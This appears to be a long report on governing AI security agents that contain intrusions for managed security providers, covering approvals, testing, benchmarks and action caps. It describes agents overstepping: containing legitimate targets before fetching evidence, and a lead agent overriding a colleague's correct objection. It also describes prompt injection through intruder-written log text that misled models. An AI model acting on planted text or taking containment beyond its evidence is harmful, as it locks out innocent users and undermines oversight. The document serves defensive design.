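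When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the threat, compared with 17% of those who worked alone. When the agent wrongly flagged a harmless email, 54% of the analysts who saw its verdict judged the email malicious, compared with 48% of those who worked alone. The second difference could easily be due to chance, and Bono concludes that analysts don't automatically accept the agent's verdict that an email is malicious.

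That conclusion is fair, but it gives a client little comfort, because a wrongful containment usually starts with a false alarm and these reviewers let more than half of the false alarms through. The scoring may have encouraged this, since they earned four points for catching a malicious email and only one for clearing a harmless one. A reviewer working overnight is under similar pressure, because missing an intrusion looks worse than locking an account unnecessarily. The estimate is also rough, because each analyst saw only one planted false alarm.

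For the factory's production server, isolating without approval became the cheaper choice once the chance of a real intrusion reached 57%, assuming a reviewer who approved 20% of unnecessary isolations and refused 10% of necessary ones. If the reviewer instead made errors at the same rates as the analysts in Microsoft's trial, who accepted 54% of false alarms and rejected 12% of correct ones, the threshold would fall to 41%. Those analysts were sorting emails, which is a different job from approving an isolation, so the factory shouldn't adopt 41%, but it should find out how often its own reviewers make these errors.

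Experienced analysts can do better when they have time. In the university study, Banstola and colleagues compared the agent's drafts with the reports six analysts filed on 108 tickets. The analysts kept some or all of the agent's text on 91% of the tickets but deleted its recommended action on 34 tickets. They evidently judged the action separately from the evidence, but they had volunteered for the study and chose which tickets to give the agent.

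The analysts also deleted the agent's stated uncertainty from 26 tickets. If an analyst forwards a request to a client without that uncertainty, the client's contact sees a stronger case than the agent made. The provider should show the agent's original estimate to everyone who has to approve the action.

#### The number of requests

People seem to check requests less carefully as they receive more of them, although the best figures come from coding. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

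Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no code of their own at risk. An analyst who answers to a client may be more careful, but the decline over a session is still a concern for any provider. If each of the 200 clients produced one request a night, a single analyst on an eight-hour shift would have 2.4 minutes for each request.

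Sending fewer approval requests may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading bank transactions. Participants who were asked to approve or reject each action allowed 40.3% of these overreaching actions.

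Another group first wrote rules for whether the agent should go ahead with a type of action, ask first, or never do it, and chose "ask" for 81% of them. They then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that still reached them. The comparison is loose because each person's rules determined which prompts appeared. Still, a client that chooses "ask first" for everything in its matrix gains little if its contact approves most requests.

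Reviewers' decisions may depend on what they are asked to approve as well as how often they are asked. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents, compared with 3% of individual prompts. A provider could therefore ask an analyst to approve one plan that lists every action and target for an incident, instead of approving each command separately. Each command would still need its own hash so that the agent couldn't add commands the analyst hadn't approved.

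The provider can also borrow Anthropic's test by occasionally sending its analysts a request they should refuse, set up so that approving it does nothing. The refusal rate would show whether the review is worth the delay.

### Whether to require confirmation

Security companies disagree about whether a person should confirm each action. Mimecast, an email security company, keeps human confirmation. Its AI examines every email that users report, and its analysts then block senders or remove malicious messages from the whole tenant, according to Help Net Security's *Mimecast introduces AI agent governance and managed threat response*. Pondurance says that Kanati can end sessions and suspend accounts by itself when its confidence is very high. Security MEA's *Sophos’ Agentic SOC Compresses Threat Response to 89 Seconds* reports Sophos's claim that its AI-based service responds in 89 seconds,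 which would leave an analyst little time to study a request.

Supporters of confirmation can point to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). This research survey concludes that the evidence doesn't yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work, and that analysts contribute accountability and knowledge of the context. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of security operations staff, found that over-reliance on language models was a central concern. But over-reliance also weakens confirmation, because an analyst who trusts the agent too much will confirm its mistakes.

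The argument for letting an AI system act without approval is that intruders move quickly and human reviewers are unreliable. It is strongest for mild actions like revoking a session, and much weaker for isolating the factory's server. Even Anthropic, which argues for fewer approval prompts, recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* favours automating only a narrow set of high-confidence actions that can do limited damage.

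A provider should therefore require confirmation for some actions but not all. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that users of commercial agents often have to choose between constant prompts and an AI reviewer they can barely control. A provider can instead use its policy check to apply written rules that the client has read and agreed to. None of these studies measured analysts approving live containment actions, so a provider should adjust its rules as it learns how its own reviewers perform.

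### The request for the accountancy firm

At 02:10 the agent revokes the finance account's sessions without requesting approval. At 02:14 somebody signs in again from the same unfamiliar device with the correct password and at 02:16 creates a mailbox rule that hides replies. The evidence is now very strong, and at 02:17 the agent requests approval to disable the account. The firm's matrix requires a phone call first and gives the firm 15 minutes to decide.

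| Part of the request | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Disable one account |
| Target | The finance account, with its unique number in the firm's tenant |
| Evidence | Log entries for both sign-ins and the new mailbox rule |
| Doubt | A partner abroad with a new laptop could explain the sign-ins, but hardly the rule |
| Effect | Nobody can use the account, and the 06:00 payroll fails if it is still disabled |
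| Milder option | Revoke the sessions again, although the intruder has the password |
| How to undo it | Reset the password and enable the account |
| Who decides | The firm's registered contact, or the analyst from 02:32 |
| Expiry | 02:47, or after one use |

The analyst revokes the sessions again, which may delay the intruder for a few minutes, and phones the contact, who answers at 02:21 and gives the code word. She doesn't know whether the partner who uses the account is travelling, so she calls him. He is at home and hasn't signed in since the afternoon, so she approves the request at 02:27. The gateway compares the hashes and disables the account.

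The mailbox rule is still there because the approval covered only the account. While the contact is on the line, the analyst sends a second request to remove the rule. He also arranges to reset the password and enable the account before 06:00 so that payroll can run.

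## Testing an agent before it may act alone

At 02:17 the agent requested approval to disable the accountancy firm's finance account, then waited ten minutes for a person to grant it. A provider that wants to avoid this delay needs evidence that the agent's requests are nearly always right. It can collect that evidence safely by having the agent recommend actions before letting it take them.

### Stages of autonomy

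| Stage | What the agent does | What the provider can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | Investigates and proposes an action, but can't carry it out | Whether analysts would have done the same |
| Approved action | Carries out the action after a person approves it | Whether the action and its reversal work in the client's systems |
| Action alone | Acts within its rules, and an analyst hears afterwards | How often clients ask for a reversal |

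Critical Start, an MDR company, keeps its riskier actions at the middle stage. According to Help Net Security's *Critical Start expands MDR capabilities with multi-agent AI system* (2026), one of the company's ten agents writes and runs response actions, but a person must authorise the sensitive ones first.

A stage should apply to one action in one workflow, because success at one task is weak evidence of success at another. An agent that recognises stolen sessions well may be poor at judging whether a program on a server is malware. Even within the stolen-session workflow, evidence that justifies signing a user out may not justify disabling the account.

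The accountancy firm has agreed in its matrix that the agent may isolate laptops alone, but this doesn't show that the agent can do it well. Until the tests are complete, the provider's own rules can still require an analyst to approve laptop isolations.

To move an action up a stage, the provider should want a long run of correct proposals and at least one rehearsed reversal. Moving it down should take much less. One serious wrongful containment is enough, and so is a cluster of smaller errors or the loss of a log the agent relies on. If the provider demotes a good agent by mistake, some actions wait a few minutes for approval, whereas a bad agent that keeps its autonomy may lock out people at dozens of clients before anyone works out what went wrong.

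### Blackpoint's agent

Blackpoint Cyber, which sells MDR through managed service providers, launched an agent in July 2026 that contains attacks on Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts without waiting for an analyst. The company claims containment takes less than two minutes on average and as little as 21 seconds (Blackpoint Cyber, 2026).

Blackpoint Cyber's chief executive, Gagan Singh, described the company's testing to Fairfield (2026), in *Blackpoint Cyber CEO Says New AI SOC Agent Marks Next Evolution*. For months the agent investigated incidents but only recommended what to do. Analysts reviewed each recommendation by asking themselves, "Is this exactly what I would have done?" The company repeated this until it was confident that the agent wasn't skipping steps. In *AI SOC That Acts in Seconds*, Blackpoint Cyber claims "documented alignment" with analysts on every class of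 threat the agent was to handle. The company has released the agent for identities only, and containment on endpoints is still "being validated", so it seems to grant authority one area at a time.

Blackpoint's release, blog post and product page, and Singh's interview, give no error rates. They don't report how often the agent agreed with the analysts, over how many cases, what share of containments affected legitimate users, what share of attacks the agent missed, or how often analysts reversed its actions. The 98% improvement that Blackpoint claims on its product page is in the speed of containment.

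Singh's description also suggests that the analysts saw the agent's conclusion before they judged it. Seeing the AI's verdict first can sway an analyst, as in Microsoft's phishing trial, so their agreement probably overstates the agent's accuracy. A provider can avoid this by having analysts record their own decisions before they see the agent's. A second analyst can settle disagreements, since the agent will sometimes be right. Asking the user the next morning also helps, because the analyst and the agent can make the same mistake.

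The choice of actions matters as well. Blackpoint Cyber's *The Clock Is Ticking* explains that when the agent's confidence passes a threshold, it suspends the account, forces a password reset and disrupts active sessions. Cases below the threshold go to an analyst with the agent's reasoning. The accountancy firm's matrix lets an agent sign the finance account out at 02:10 but not suspend it, so a provider that resells a service like this should ask whether it can switch on each action separately.

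### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose an agent handles 20,000 cases, of which 200 are real intrusions. It catches 99% of the intrusions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless cases.

| | Agent contains | Agent leaves alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real intrusion | 198 | 2 | 200 |
| Harmless | 99 | 19,701 | 19,800 |
| Total | 297 | 19,703 | 20,000 |

The agent is right in 19,899 of 20,000 cases (99.5%), but 99 of its 297 containments, or one in three, are of legitimate users. This share is high because harmless cases outnumber intrusions by 99 to 1, so wrongly containing even 0.5% of them produces many errors. An agent that never contained anything would be right in 99% of the same cases.

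If a test contains a larger share of real intrusions than clients see, it can make wrongful containments look rarer than they will be in use. For example, if a vendor tests an agent on 10,000 intrusions and 10,000 harmless cases, and it contains 9,900 intruders and 50 legitimate users, only about one action in 200 is wrong. A provider should ask what share of the vendor's test cases were real intrusions and compare it with the share among its own clients' cases.

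To reduce the share of flags that are wrong to about one in 20 in the original example, the agent could wrongly flag only ten of the 19,800 harmless cases, or 0.05%. That is a tenth of its current rate.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale with individual detection rules. Elastic, a search and security software company, gives the example of a rule that fired 50 times, 48 of them false alarms. An agent that called all 50 harmless would be right 96% of the time but miss both real alerts.

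### How many cases are enough

Suppose the agent makes no errors in n independent test cases. The highest error rate p that is still reasonably compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, solves:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If an agent makes no errors in 300 test cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 1%, because an agent that was wrong 1% of the time would get through 300 cases without an error only about once in 20 tries. For 40 error-free cases from a single client, the bound is about 7%. When there are no errors, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. A single error in 300 raises the bound to 1.6%, and the provider would then need about 475 cases in total, with no further errors, to get back to 1%.

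The meaning of the result depends on which cases the provider counts. If the 300 are harmless cases, the test shows that the agent wrongly flags fewer than about 1% of them. In the example above, an agent with a 1% rate would contain 198 legitimate users and 198 intruders, so half its actions would be wrong. If the 300 are containments that the agent proposed, the test shows that fewer than about 1% of its actions are wrong, which is what the client cares about.

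Proposed containments are slow to collect. The agent in the example proposes 297 in 20,000 cases, so if those cases came evenly from 200 clients, each client would supply one or two proposals. Missed intrusions are even harder to collect, because 300 randomly chosen cases would contain about three real intrusions. A provider can add intrusions by staging attacks on test accounts, although an agent may spot staged attacks more easily than real ones.

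#### Pooling results from several clients

When the agent proposes only one or two actions at each client, the provider has to combine results across clients. This is reasonable when the agent has the same kind of evidence at each client and the staff behave in similar ways. For stolen sessions, the clients should use the same identity service, keep the same logs, and have staff who travel and change devices about equally often. Several dozen accountancy firms on Microsoft 365 might qualify, but a clinic might not if temporary doctors sign in from their own devices every week.

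A low average error rate can hide high error rates at a few clients. Suppose the agent wrongly flags 20% of harmless cases at ten clients and none at the other 190. If every client supplies the same number of cases, the pooled rate is 1%. Testing 40 harmless cases at one of the ten clients would almost certainly reveal a wrong flag. But if the agent's error rate at a client were 5%, 40 harmless cases would include no wrong flags about one time in eight. A short local trial can therefore reveal a client where the agent does much worse than average, but it isn't enough by itself to certify the agent.

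The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If one contractor's new VPN sets off 300 similar alerts, an agent that judges the first correctly will probably judge the rest correctly too, so the provider should count them as roughly one case.

After some months of pooled testing, the provider's record might look like this. The figures are invented, and the limits are a judgement about how much harm each mistake does, like the thresholds for when acting is better than asking.

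| Action | Proposals tested | Wrong | Error rate probably below | Provider's limit | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke sessions | 400 | 6 | 3% | 5% | Action alone |
| Isolate a laptop | 150 | 5 | 7% | 5% | Approved action |
| Disable an account | 120 | 0 | 2.5% | 1% | Approved action |
| Isolate a server | 6 | 0 | 39% | 1% | Recommendation only |

The agent has made six mistakes with sessions and none with servers, but it is ready to act alone only on sessions. At this pace, it may never be ready to isolate servers alone. People should probably keep permanent control of actions that are rare and very harmful when done wrongly.

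### When the model or the prompt changes

Elastic reports that its own security team raised the accuracy of its agents' verdicts from 60% to 92% without switching models. The team did this by giving the agents instructions written for each detection rule, personnel data such as whether someone is about to leave the company, and the reasons analysts gave for closing similar cases in the past 30 days.

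Elastic reported these figures itself, and they measure how well the agent sorts alerts, which is easier than choosing a containment action. The later figure may be slightly too high, because Elastic checks verdicts against the analysts' closing reasons, and analysts can now accept a verdict and close the case with one click. But if better context can add 32 percentage points, a careless edit to a prompt could plausibly lower the figure by as much. Test results from before the edit would then be weak evidence of how the agent performs now.

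Some agents change without anyone editing them. Elastic's prompt tells the agent to treat analysts' closing reasons as the truth, so one analyst's mistake could mislead the agent about similar cases for a month. Blackpoint Cyber says its model keeps retraining on analysts' decisions "with every incident it processes", so the months of comparison before launch tested earlier versions of the model. Retraining may well improve it, but a client can't tell without new test results. CrowdStrike warns that an agent's accuracy "will inevitably drift" unless experts keep reviewing its decisions.

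A full test after every small change would take months. A provider can avoid most of that work by keeping a set of old cases with known outcomes, including every case the agent once got wrong, and running the old and new versions of the agent on all of them. Analysts then only need to review the cases where the two versions disagree. If the versions disagree on 60 of 20,000 cases, the review takes a day or two.

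A new version of the agent should make recommendations on live cases for a few weeks while the old version continues to act. Testing on old cases can't replace this step, because a model that retrains on analysts' decisions may already have learned the answers. The provider should also lock any model it buys to an exact version. If the vendor retrains the model continuously, the provider should ask for the changes in batches it can test.

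### What published tests measure

Published research can't yet replace any of this testing, because the published tests either end before containment or take place in simulated networks, where containment doesn't disrupt anyone's work.

#### Agents that contain too much

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) let four models take containment actions against a simulated attack. The attacker phishes an employee, uses the stolen password, moves to another computer and tries to take data out. The agent has 15 steps to search logs, read emails, isolate computers, block domains and reset users. Each model ran through 40 episodes.

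| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Average step of first containment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 3.07 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 | 3.45 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 | 2.61 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 | 2.37 |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they also often contained targets that were not part of it. They took roughly half or more of their actions before fetching any trustworthy evidence about the target. The model with the fewest wrong containments also got the lowest score, because the scoring gives a full point for a correct action and takes off only half a point for a wrong one, up to a cap. Barnes warns against using the score alone to decide on deployment.

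The simulation also included misleading instructions planted in the evidence. Those that fitted their context were the most effective, leading the models to act on planted details in 15% to 25% of cases.

Newer models have since replaced all four, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how a current agent would behave. Every episode also contains a real attack, so the test can't measure how often an agent would lock someone out when there is no attack. During development, the models were less likely to take containment actions when the evidence looked unrealistic, so an artificial test can make an agent seem more cautious than it will be in real use.

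#### AgentSOC and SOC-bench

Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, built a prototype that chooses among containment actions. A language model proposes several explanations for an alert, and a second program checks each one against a map of the network and its permissions. A third program then ranks the possible actions:

score = 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact

In the only worked example, an intruder uses a finance employee's phished password to approach a database. Isolating the employee's computer scores 0.599, disabling the account 0.498 and monitoring 0.105, so the system recommends isolation. The ranking depends heavily on the impact figure for isolation, 0.15, which comes from a simple rule rather than any record of lost work. If the impact were 0.50, isolation would score 0.494 and the system would recommend disabling the account instead. The formula also leaves out the probability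 that the intrusion is real.

Roy and Singh tested the prototype on 5,000 sign-in events from Los Alamos National Laboratory and an invented network of 50 nodes. They measured speed, and the whole process took about half a second. Every action was a dry run, so nobody could have been locked out. Roy and Singh claim more consistent triage and safer containment, but they didn't measure wrongful containment.

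*Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (Cai, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) describes SOC-bench, a test designed around the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. One of its five tasks is to recommend containment. Every 30 minutes of the simulated attack, an AI system receives new logs and reports which actions it would take, on which computers or accounts, and why. Graders award up to 20 points for the actions, 40 for the targets and 40 for the reasoning, and take off 20 for failing at any of them.

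The design scores the target separately from the action and sometimes treats doing nothing as the correct answer, and both features are worth copying for a provider. But a wrong action loses the same 20 points as a missing one, although isolating a healthy server and failing to isolate an infected one can cost a client very different amounts. Cai and colleagues also acknowledge that several responses may be valid at the same moment, which makes an answer key hard to write. Their paper presents only a design, with no results from any AI system.

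#### Newer tests

The strongest recent scores are on investigation tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested newer models on 31 questions about two recorded attacks and gave them tools to search the logs. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 93.9% of the points. However, the questions have been public for years, and some models could answer a substantial number without looking at the logs. Safety filters also affected five of Claude Fable 5's 93 runs. A provider should find out what its agent does when the underlying model refuses to continue partway through an incident.

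*SecRespond* (2026) tests agents on work closer to a provider's. It uses ten simulated intrusions, chosen to resemble the mix found on 372 real compromised cloud computers. The agent examines a snapshot of the computer and writes a repair plan, so a bad plan causes no disruption.

In *PocketAgents* (2026), agents blocked attacks on a test network. In the five trials where they failed to contain the attack, it infected seven computers and took four files. One failure occurred because the model didn't format its report as required, which is a reason to test the whole system and not only the model's judgement. All the trials contained attacks, so the experiment "cannot estimate a false-positive rate".

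*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) adds simulated employees, so the network has ordinary activity as well as an attacker. The researchers report that they had to drop an action that removed user accounts, because the attacker usually took over the main administrator account and removing it broke the machine. They also mistakenly credited their defending agents with stopping the attacker. They discovered the error when an agent that did nothing also performed very well, because the attacker hadn't been attacking.

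In its own trials, a provider can compare the agent under test with one that never acts. If the two get nearly the same result, the trial probably contains too few real intrusions to justify releasing any agent.

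## Limiting and reversing wrong actions

Even an agent that has passed its tests will sometimes contain the wrong account or computer. The fault can also lie outside the agent, in a detection rule, a log or the provider's own systems. A provider therefore needs limits on how far a wrong action can spread before someone notices, and a reliable way to undo it.

### How containment goes wrong

#### Mistaken judgement

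An agent can recognise a real intrusion and still respond badly. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, gave a small language model 54 alerts from three staged attacks. The model could choose only from a short list of actions, and every action waited for approval. For password guessing, all 36 actions it proposed were correct. When a malicious program was running, it rightly proposed stopping a process but took the target from the wrong part of the alert. When an intruder was using a valid account, it four times proposed blocking the intruder's network address but never proposed disabling the account.

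Koutidis and colleagues count both errors as contained, because their software would have rejected the malformed target and because blocking an address was on the permitted list. The second claim is generous, since an intruder with a valid account can return from another address, so the block might have achieved very little. The software also checks only the form of a target, so it would accept the ID of a harmless process.

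Adding a second agent doesn't necessarily prevent a wrong action. In a simulated incident in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), the lead agent contained one VPN gateway, a server through which staff connect from outside. An analyst agent correctly identified a different gateway as the compromised one and objected, but the lead agent wouldn't change the target. When two agents disagree about a target, the provider's software should hold the action and call a human analyst.

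#### A faulty rule shared by all clients

A detection rule defines what security software treats as malicious. Providers and their suppliers use the same rules for many clients, so one bad rule can cause the same wrongful containment across those clients. This happened several times in 2025 and 2026 without any AI agent making the decision.

On 29 June 2026, Microsoft Defender began treating part of Datto RMM as malware. Providers use Datto RMM, a Kaseya product, to manage clients' computers remotely. Affected computers appeared offline and providers could no longer manage them through the product, according to Kaseya's *Datto RMM* (2026). Microsoft corrected the rule the same day but had no automated way to reverse the quarantine, so someone had to repair the computers by hand. Kaseya (2026) had reported a similar false alarm on 20 May.

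A mistake can also pass from one security product to another. *Rapid response to security incident*, by the IT provider Mechdyne, describes a New Year's Day incident in which a Defender update wrongly flagged a file from N-able, another maker of management software. On computers that Mechdyne managed, SentinelOne, a different company's product, reacted to the update by quarantining the file and disconnecting the computers from the network.

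Accounts are just as exposed to wrong actions. On 20 April 2025, administrators at many organisations found users locked out after Microsoft Entra ID reported that the users' credentials had leaked, according to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*. Microsoft's explanation, according to Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025), was that it had mistakenly stored some users' tokens in its logs and accidentally set off the alerts when it cancelled the tokens as a precaution.

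In an unverified forum post reproduced on the website Wancore, an administrator at a managed service provider wrote that about a third of the provider's own accounts were locked that day. If so, some of the people who had to restore clients' access may have needed to restore their own first.

#### An intruder who provokes lockouts

An intruder who knows that a provider contains threats automatically can try to make innocent accounts look compromised. Rapid7's *MDR Vendor Must-Haves, Part 7* lists this as a way to stop a company from operating. Rapid7 was promoting a service in which people review each action, and it names no victims, but the tactic is plausible. Many sign-in services lock an account after repeated failed attempts, so an outsider can cause lockouts without knowing any passwords. Elastic's *Microsoft Entra ID Exccessive Account Lockouts Detected* describes a rule for detecting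 lockouts that affect many users at once.

The best protection is to require evidence that an outsider can't easily produce. Failed sign-ins might justify blocking their source, but they shouldn't justify disabling the account. The accountancy firm's rule for stolen sessions already does this by requiring a session that is actually in use.

#### Misleading text

Intruders can write some of the text in the logs and emails that agents read. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) gives the example of cloud storage, where logs record file names and request details exactly as the sender supplied them. An intruder could use such text to suggest that a healthy server is infected, or that the intrusion is an authorised test.

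Models that are cautious about containment can still be misled by planted text. In the simulation by Barnes, Sonnet 4.5 had the fewest episodes with a wrong containment, yet it acted on planted details in 20% of cases when the text fitted its context. It never followed crude instructions.

A provider can put a filter in front of the agent. Koutidis and colleagues used a language model to screen text before it reached the main model. Without the filter, the main model recognised 50 of 200 planted texts. The filter caught 189 and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines, but it raised the median time per check from 0.3 to 14 seconds.

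That is a large improvement, but an intruder can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 5.5% chance of getting past the filter, an intruder who made 13 attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Most of the test texts came from general collections of harmful requests to chatbots, so the result is only weak evidence of how the filter would handle text written to get one particular server isolated.

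The agent's software can also separate the log fields that the cloud service generates from those that an outsider supplies, as *Agentic Cloud Decoys* recommends. The software should shorten the outsider's text, mark it as data, and never use it to link events.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) suggests comparing several kinds of evidence before acting. The software accepts the evidence only if the measured disagreement is below a limit that engineers set beforehand using clean data. At the factory, for instance, an analyst should review the case if a log entry indicates that the production server is spreading malware but the firewall shows no unusual connections from it. The check can still fail when the sources agree but are all wrong.

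#### A compromised provider

In July 2021, criminals exploited flaws in VSA, a Kaseya product that providers use to manage clients' computers, to install ransomware. Kaseya estimated that the attack reached fewer than 60 of its direct customers but up to 1,500 businesses downstream. Splashtop's *How MSPs Can Help Reduce Cyberattack Damage* quotes a February 2022 warning from American, British and Australian agencies that ransomware attacks through providers would probably increase.

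On 11 November 2026, intruders used ScreenConnect, a remote support product, to install their own remote-access software on at least 288 computers at 48 organisations. They reached about a third of the computers in the first ten minutes. These figures come from the security company Huntress, as reported in *SCKit ScreenConnect attacks* by Splashtop, which sells a competing product. Huntress linked the attacks to an add-on that accepted a blank access key if an administrator had never set one. Capstone Technologies Group's *ScreenConnect Attacks Breach MSPs and Impact Dozens of Organizations* reports that the intruders compromised at least six managed service providers.

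An intruder inside a provider's systems could use the agent's access to isolate computers or to release infected ones. Limits in the provider's software won't stop an intruder who can bypass that software. Low limits might not help much either, since the November intruders needed only about six computers per organisation. To protect itself from such an intruder, a client has to rely on narrow grants of access that it can revoke itself.

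### Action caps and automatic stops

An action cap limits how many containment actions the provider's software will carry out in a given time. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, includes one in its Cortex XDR product. An administrator can set the maximum number of computers that automation rules may isolate within a chosen number of hours (Palo Alto Networks, *Automation settings*, 2024), or switch the limit off.

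Suppose a faulty rule matches 40 computers at each of the provider's 200 clients, and the agent isolates every match.

| Limit | Calculation | Computers isolated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 × 200 | 8,000 |
| Five at each client | 5 × 200 | 1,000 |
| A stop across all clients after 25 | 25 in total | 25 |

The provider-wide stop prevents far more harm, but the cap for each client is still useful because without it, a small clinic could lose all 25 computers. With both limits, the worst case is five computers at each of five clients.

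These figures depend on how the software counts. If the cap is five an hour and the count restarts every hour, the faulty rule will have isolated all 40 computers at each client by the eighth hour. Once the cap is reached, it should therefore block further isolations until a person has looked at the cases and reset the count.

The software should also count an action when it sends the command. In the QNET case, Microsoft recorded that the isolation playbook took 12 seconds. If an agent sent ten commands a second and the software counted only completed isolations, the agent would have sent about 145 commands before the 25th isolation finished.

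The stop should depend on what is normal for the provider. If the agent usually isolates one computer a year at each client, the provider sees about one isolation every two days, so 25 in an hour would be extraordinary. A rule that matches at five unrelated clients within a few minutes is suspicious, and the provider could stop that rule well before the total reaches 25.

Many companies lack a basic automatic stop for their own AI agents. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* reports a survey of 418 IT and security workers by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. When an agent exceeds its task, 11% of respondents block the action automatically, 38% hold it until a person approves it, and 24% only record it.

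### Staged rollout

A provider can find many faulty rules before they reach all 200 clients by releasing each new rule in stages. The rule can first recommend actions without taking them, then act at two clients, then at 20, and finally at all 200. If it matches 40 computers at each of the first two clients, it isolates at most 80 computers at that stage, or ten if isolations are capped at five per client.

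On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update for its security software to customers around the world without releasing it in stages. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Many couldn't run long enough to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. A faulty containment rule would spread in the same way, though this update wasn't a containment action. CrowdStrike later said it would release such updates in stages, starting with a small group.

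Staged rollout can miss problems if the first clients don't resemble the rest. Testing a rule at two accountancy firms may not show how it affects the software a factory uses. The provider also can't wait a week at each stage when it needs a rule to contain an attack already under way. It may have to release that rule quickly and require an analyst to approve the first few actions.

An old rule can also go wrong when other software changes. On 13 June 2025, a Bitdefender rule for a known family of malware began blocking a harmless script Microsoft had just included in a Windows update. According to Bitdefender's *False positive detection for powershell scripts* (2025), the company's monitoring detected the unusual activity at 00:35 UTC, and Bitdefender issued a corrected rule at 03:17. Testing the original rule in stages would not have revealed the problem, because the script was new. A cap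 or an automatic stop could still have limited the damage in the two hours and 42 minutes before the correction.

### A stop switch for the client

A client may notice a mistaken containment before the provider does, because its staff can't work. The client therefore needs a quick way to stop the agent.

Existing products give clients varying degrees of control over containment. Rapid7 says clients can cancel or speed up a containment action through Slack. Microsoft says an administrator can exclude particular users and devices from automatic containment in Defender, but must open a support case to turn the feature off completely. A support case is too slow for a factory whose computers are being disconnected from the network one after another.

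The client could end the provider's access, for instance by terminating the GDAP relationship. This would stop an agent that depends on that access, but the provider's analysts would lose access too and couldn't help restore anything. A stop switch should block new containment actions and cancel pending ones, while leaving analysts able to investigate and release computers. It shouldn't release computers automatically, since some may be infected.

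The client's switch for stopping automated containment has to work even when the client's email and computers don't, so a phone line with a code word is a sensible backup. An intruder might also use the switch. The provider should stop automated containment immediately, then phone a registered contact to confirm the request, and have an analyst handle urgent cases until the contact responds.

### When a cap stops the response to real ransomware

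Ransomware can also cause a sudden burst of isolations, so a cap may stop the agent while the attack is still spreading. If ransomware is spreading to 60 of the factory's computers, a cap of five leaves 55 of them connected. At one computer every ten seconds, the ransomware would encrypt 18 more during a three-minute wait for an analyst.

A provider-wide stop creates a similar risk when intruders attack several clients at once. *Major Ransomware Groups Among Biggest Attackers Of MSP Customers* (Alspach, 2026) reports a CrowdStrike manager's claim that the group behind Akira ransomware increased its attacks by 134% in a year and is the biggest attacker of providers' customers. An intruder could also provoke five harmless isolations to use up a client's cap before starting the real attack.

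A fast human override answers much of this objection. When the agent reaches a cap, the software should immediately page an analyst and show which computers are waiting to be isolated and what evidence they share. If the analyst sees files being encrypted at the factory, she can approve the next 50 isolations in one step. She should be able to do this without lifting the stop at the other 199 clients.

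The provider can also set a higher cap for stronger evidence. A faulty rule usually matches one file or pattern, so someone should check after five isolations based only on a single rule. The cap could be 50 for computers that are visibly encrypting files. While the agent waits for a check, it can continue with narrower actions, such as disabling the account spreading the ransomware.

Even with these measures, caps can delay containment of a real attack. A provider with an analyst on duty all night can set low caps, because the analyst can override them in a minute or two. A provider without one should probably allow more isolations at a single client while encryption is under way, and keep the strict stop for rules that match at many clients at once.

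### Layered limits in network operations

Cloud companies face a related problem when software repairs their networks automatically. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes AI agents that diagnose and fix faults in routers, firewalls and other equipment at a major cloud provider. The system applies its limits in sequence:

1. It classifies the action by risk and checks that the device is within the agent's scope. It also limits how often agents may act and how many devices they may affect at once.
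2. It estimates the "blast radius", meaning the services and customers that would suffer if the action went wrong. It checks whether spare equipment could take over and whether other work in progress would make the damage worse. If the estimate is too high, it blocks the action and calls an engineer.
3. It saves the device's configuration and then makes the change.
4. It checks the device's health and keeps watching for a set period. If the device gets worse, it restores the saved configuration automatically.
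5. If repairs in one category fail too often, it reduces the agent's autonomy for that category. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can fall back to giving advice.

Malik reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood incidents without human help, in minutes instead of hours. Fewer than 5% of cases involved an unnecessary repair, and none of these repairs affected customers. No action exceeded its predicted blast radius.

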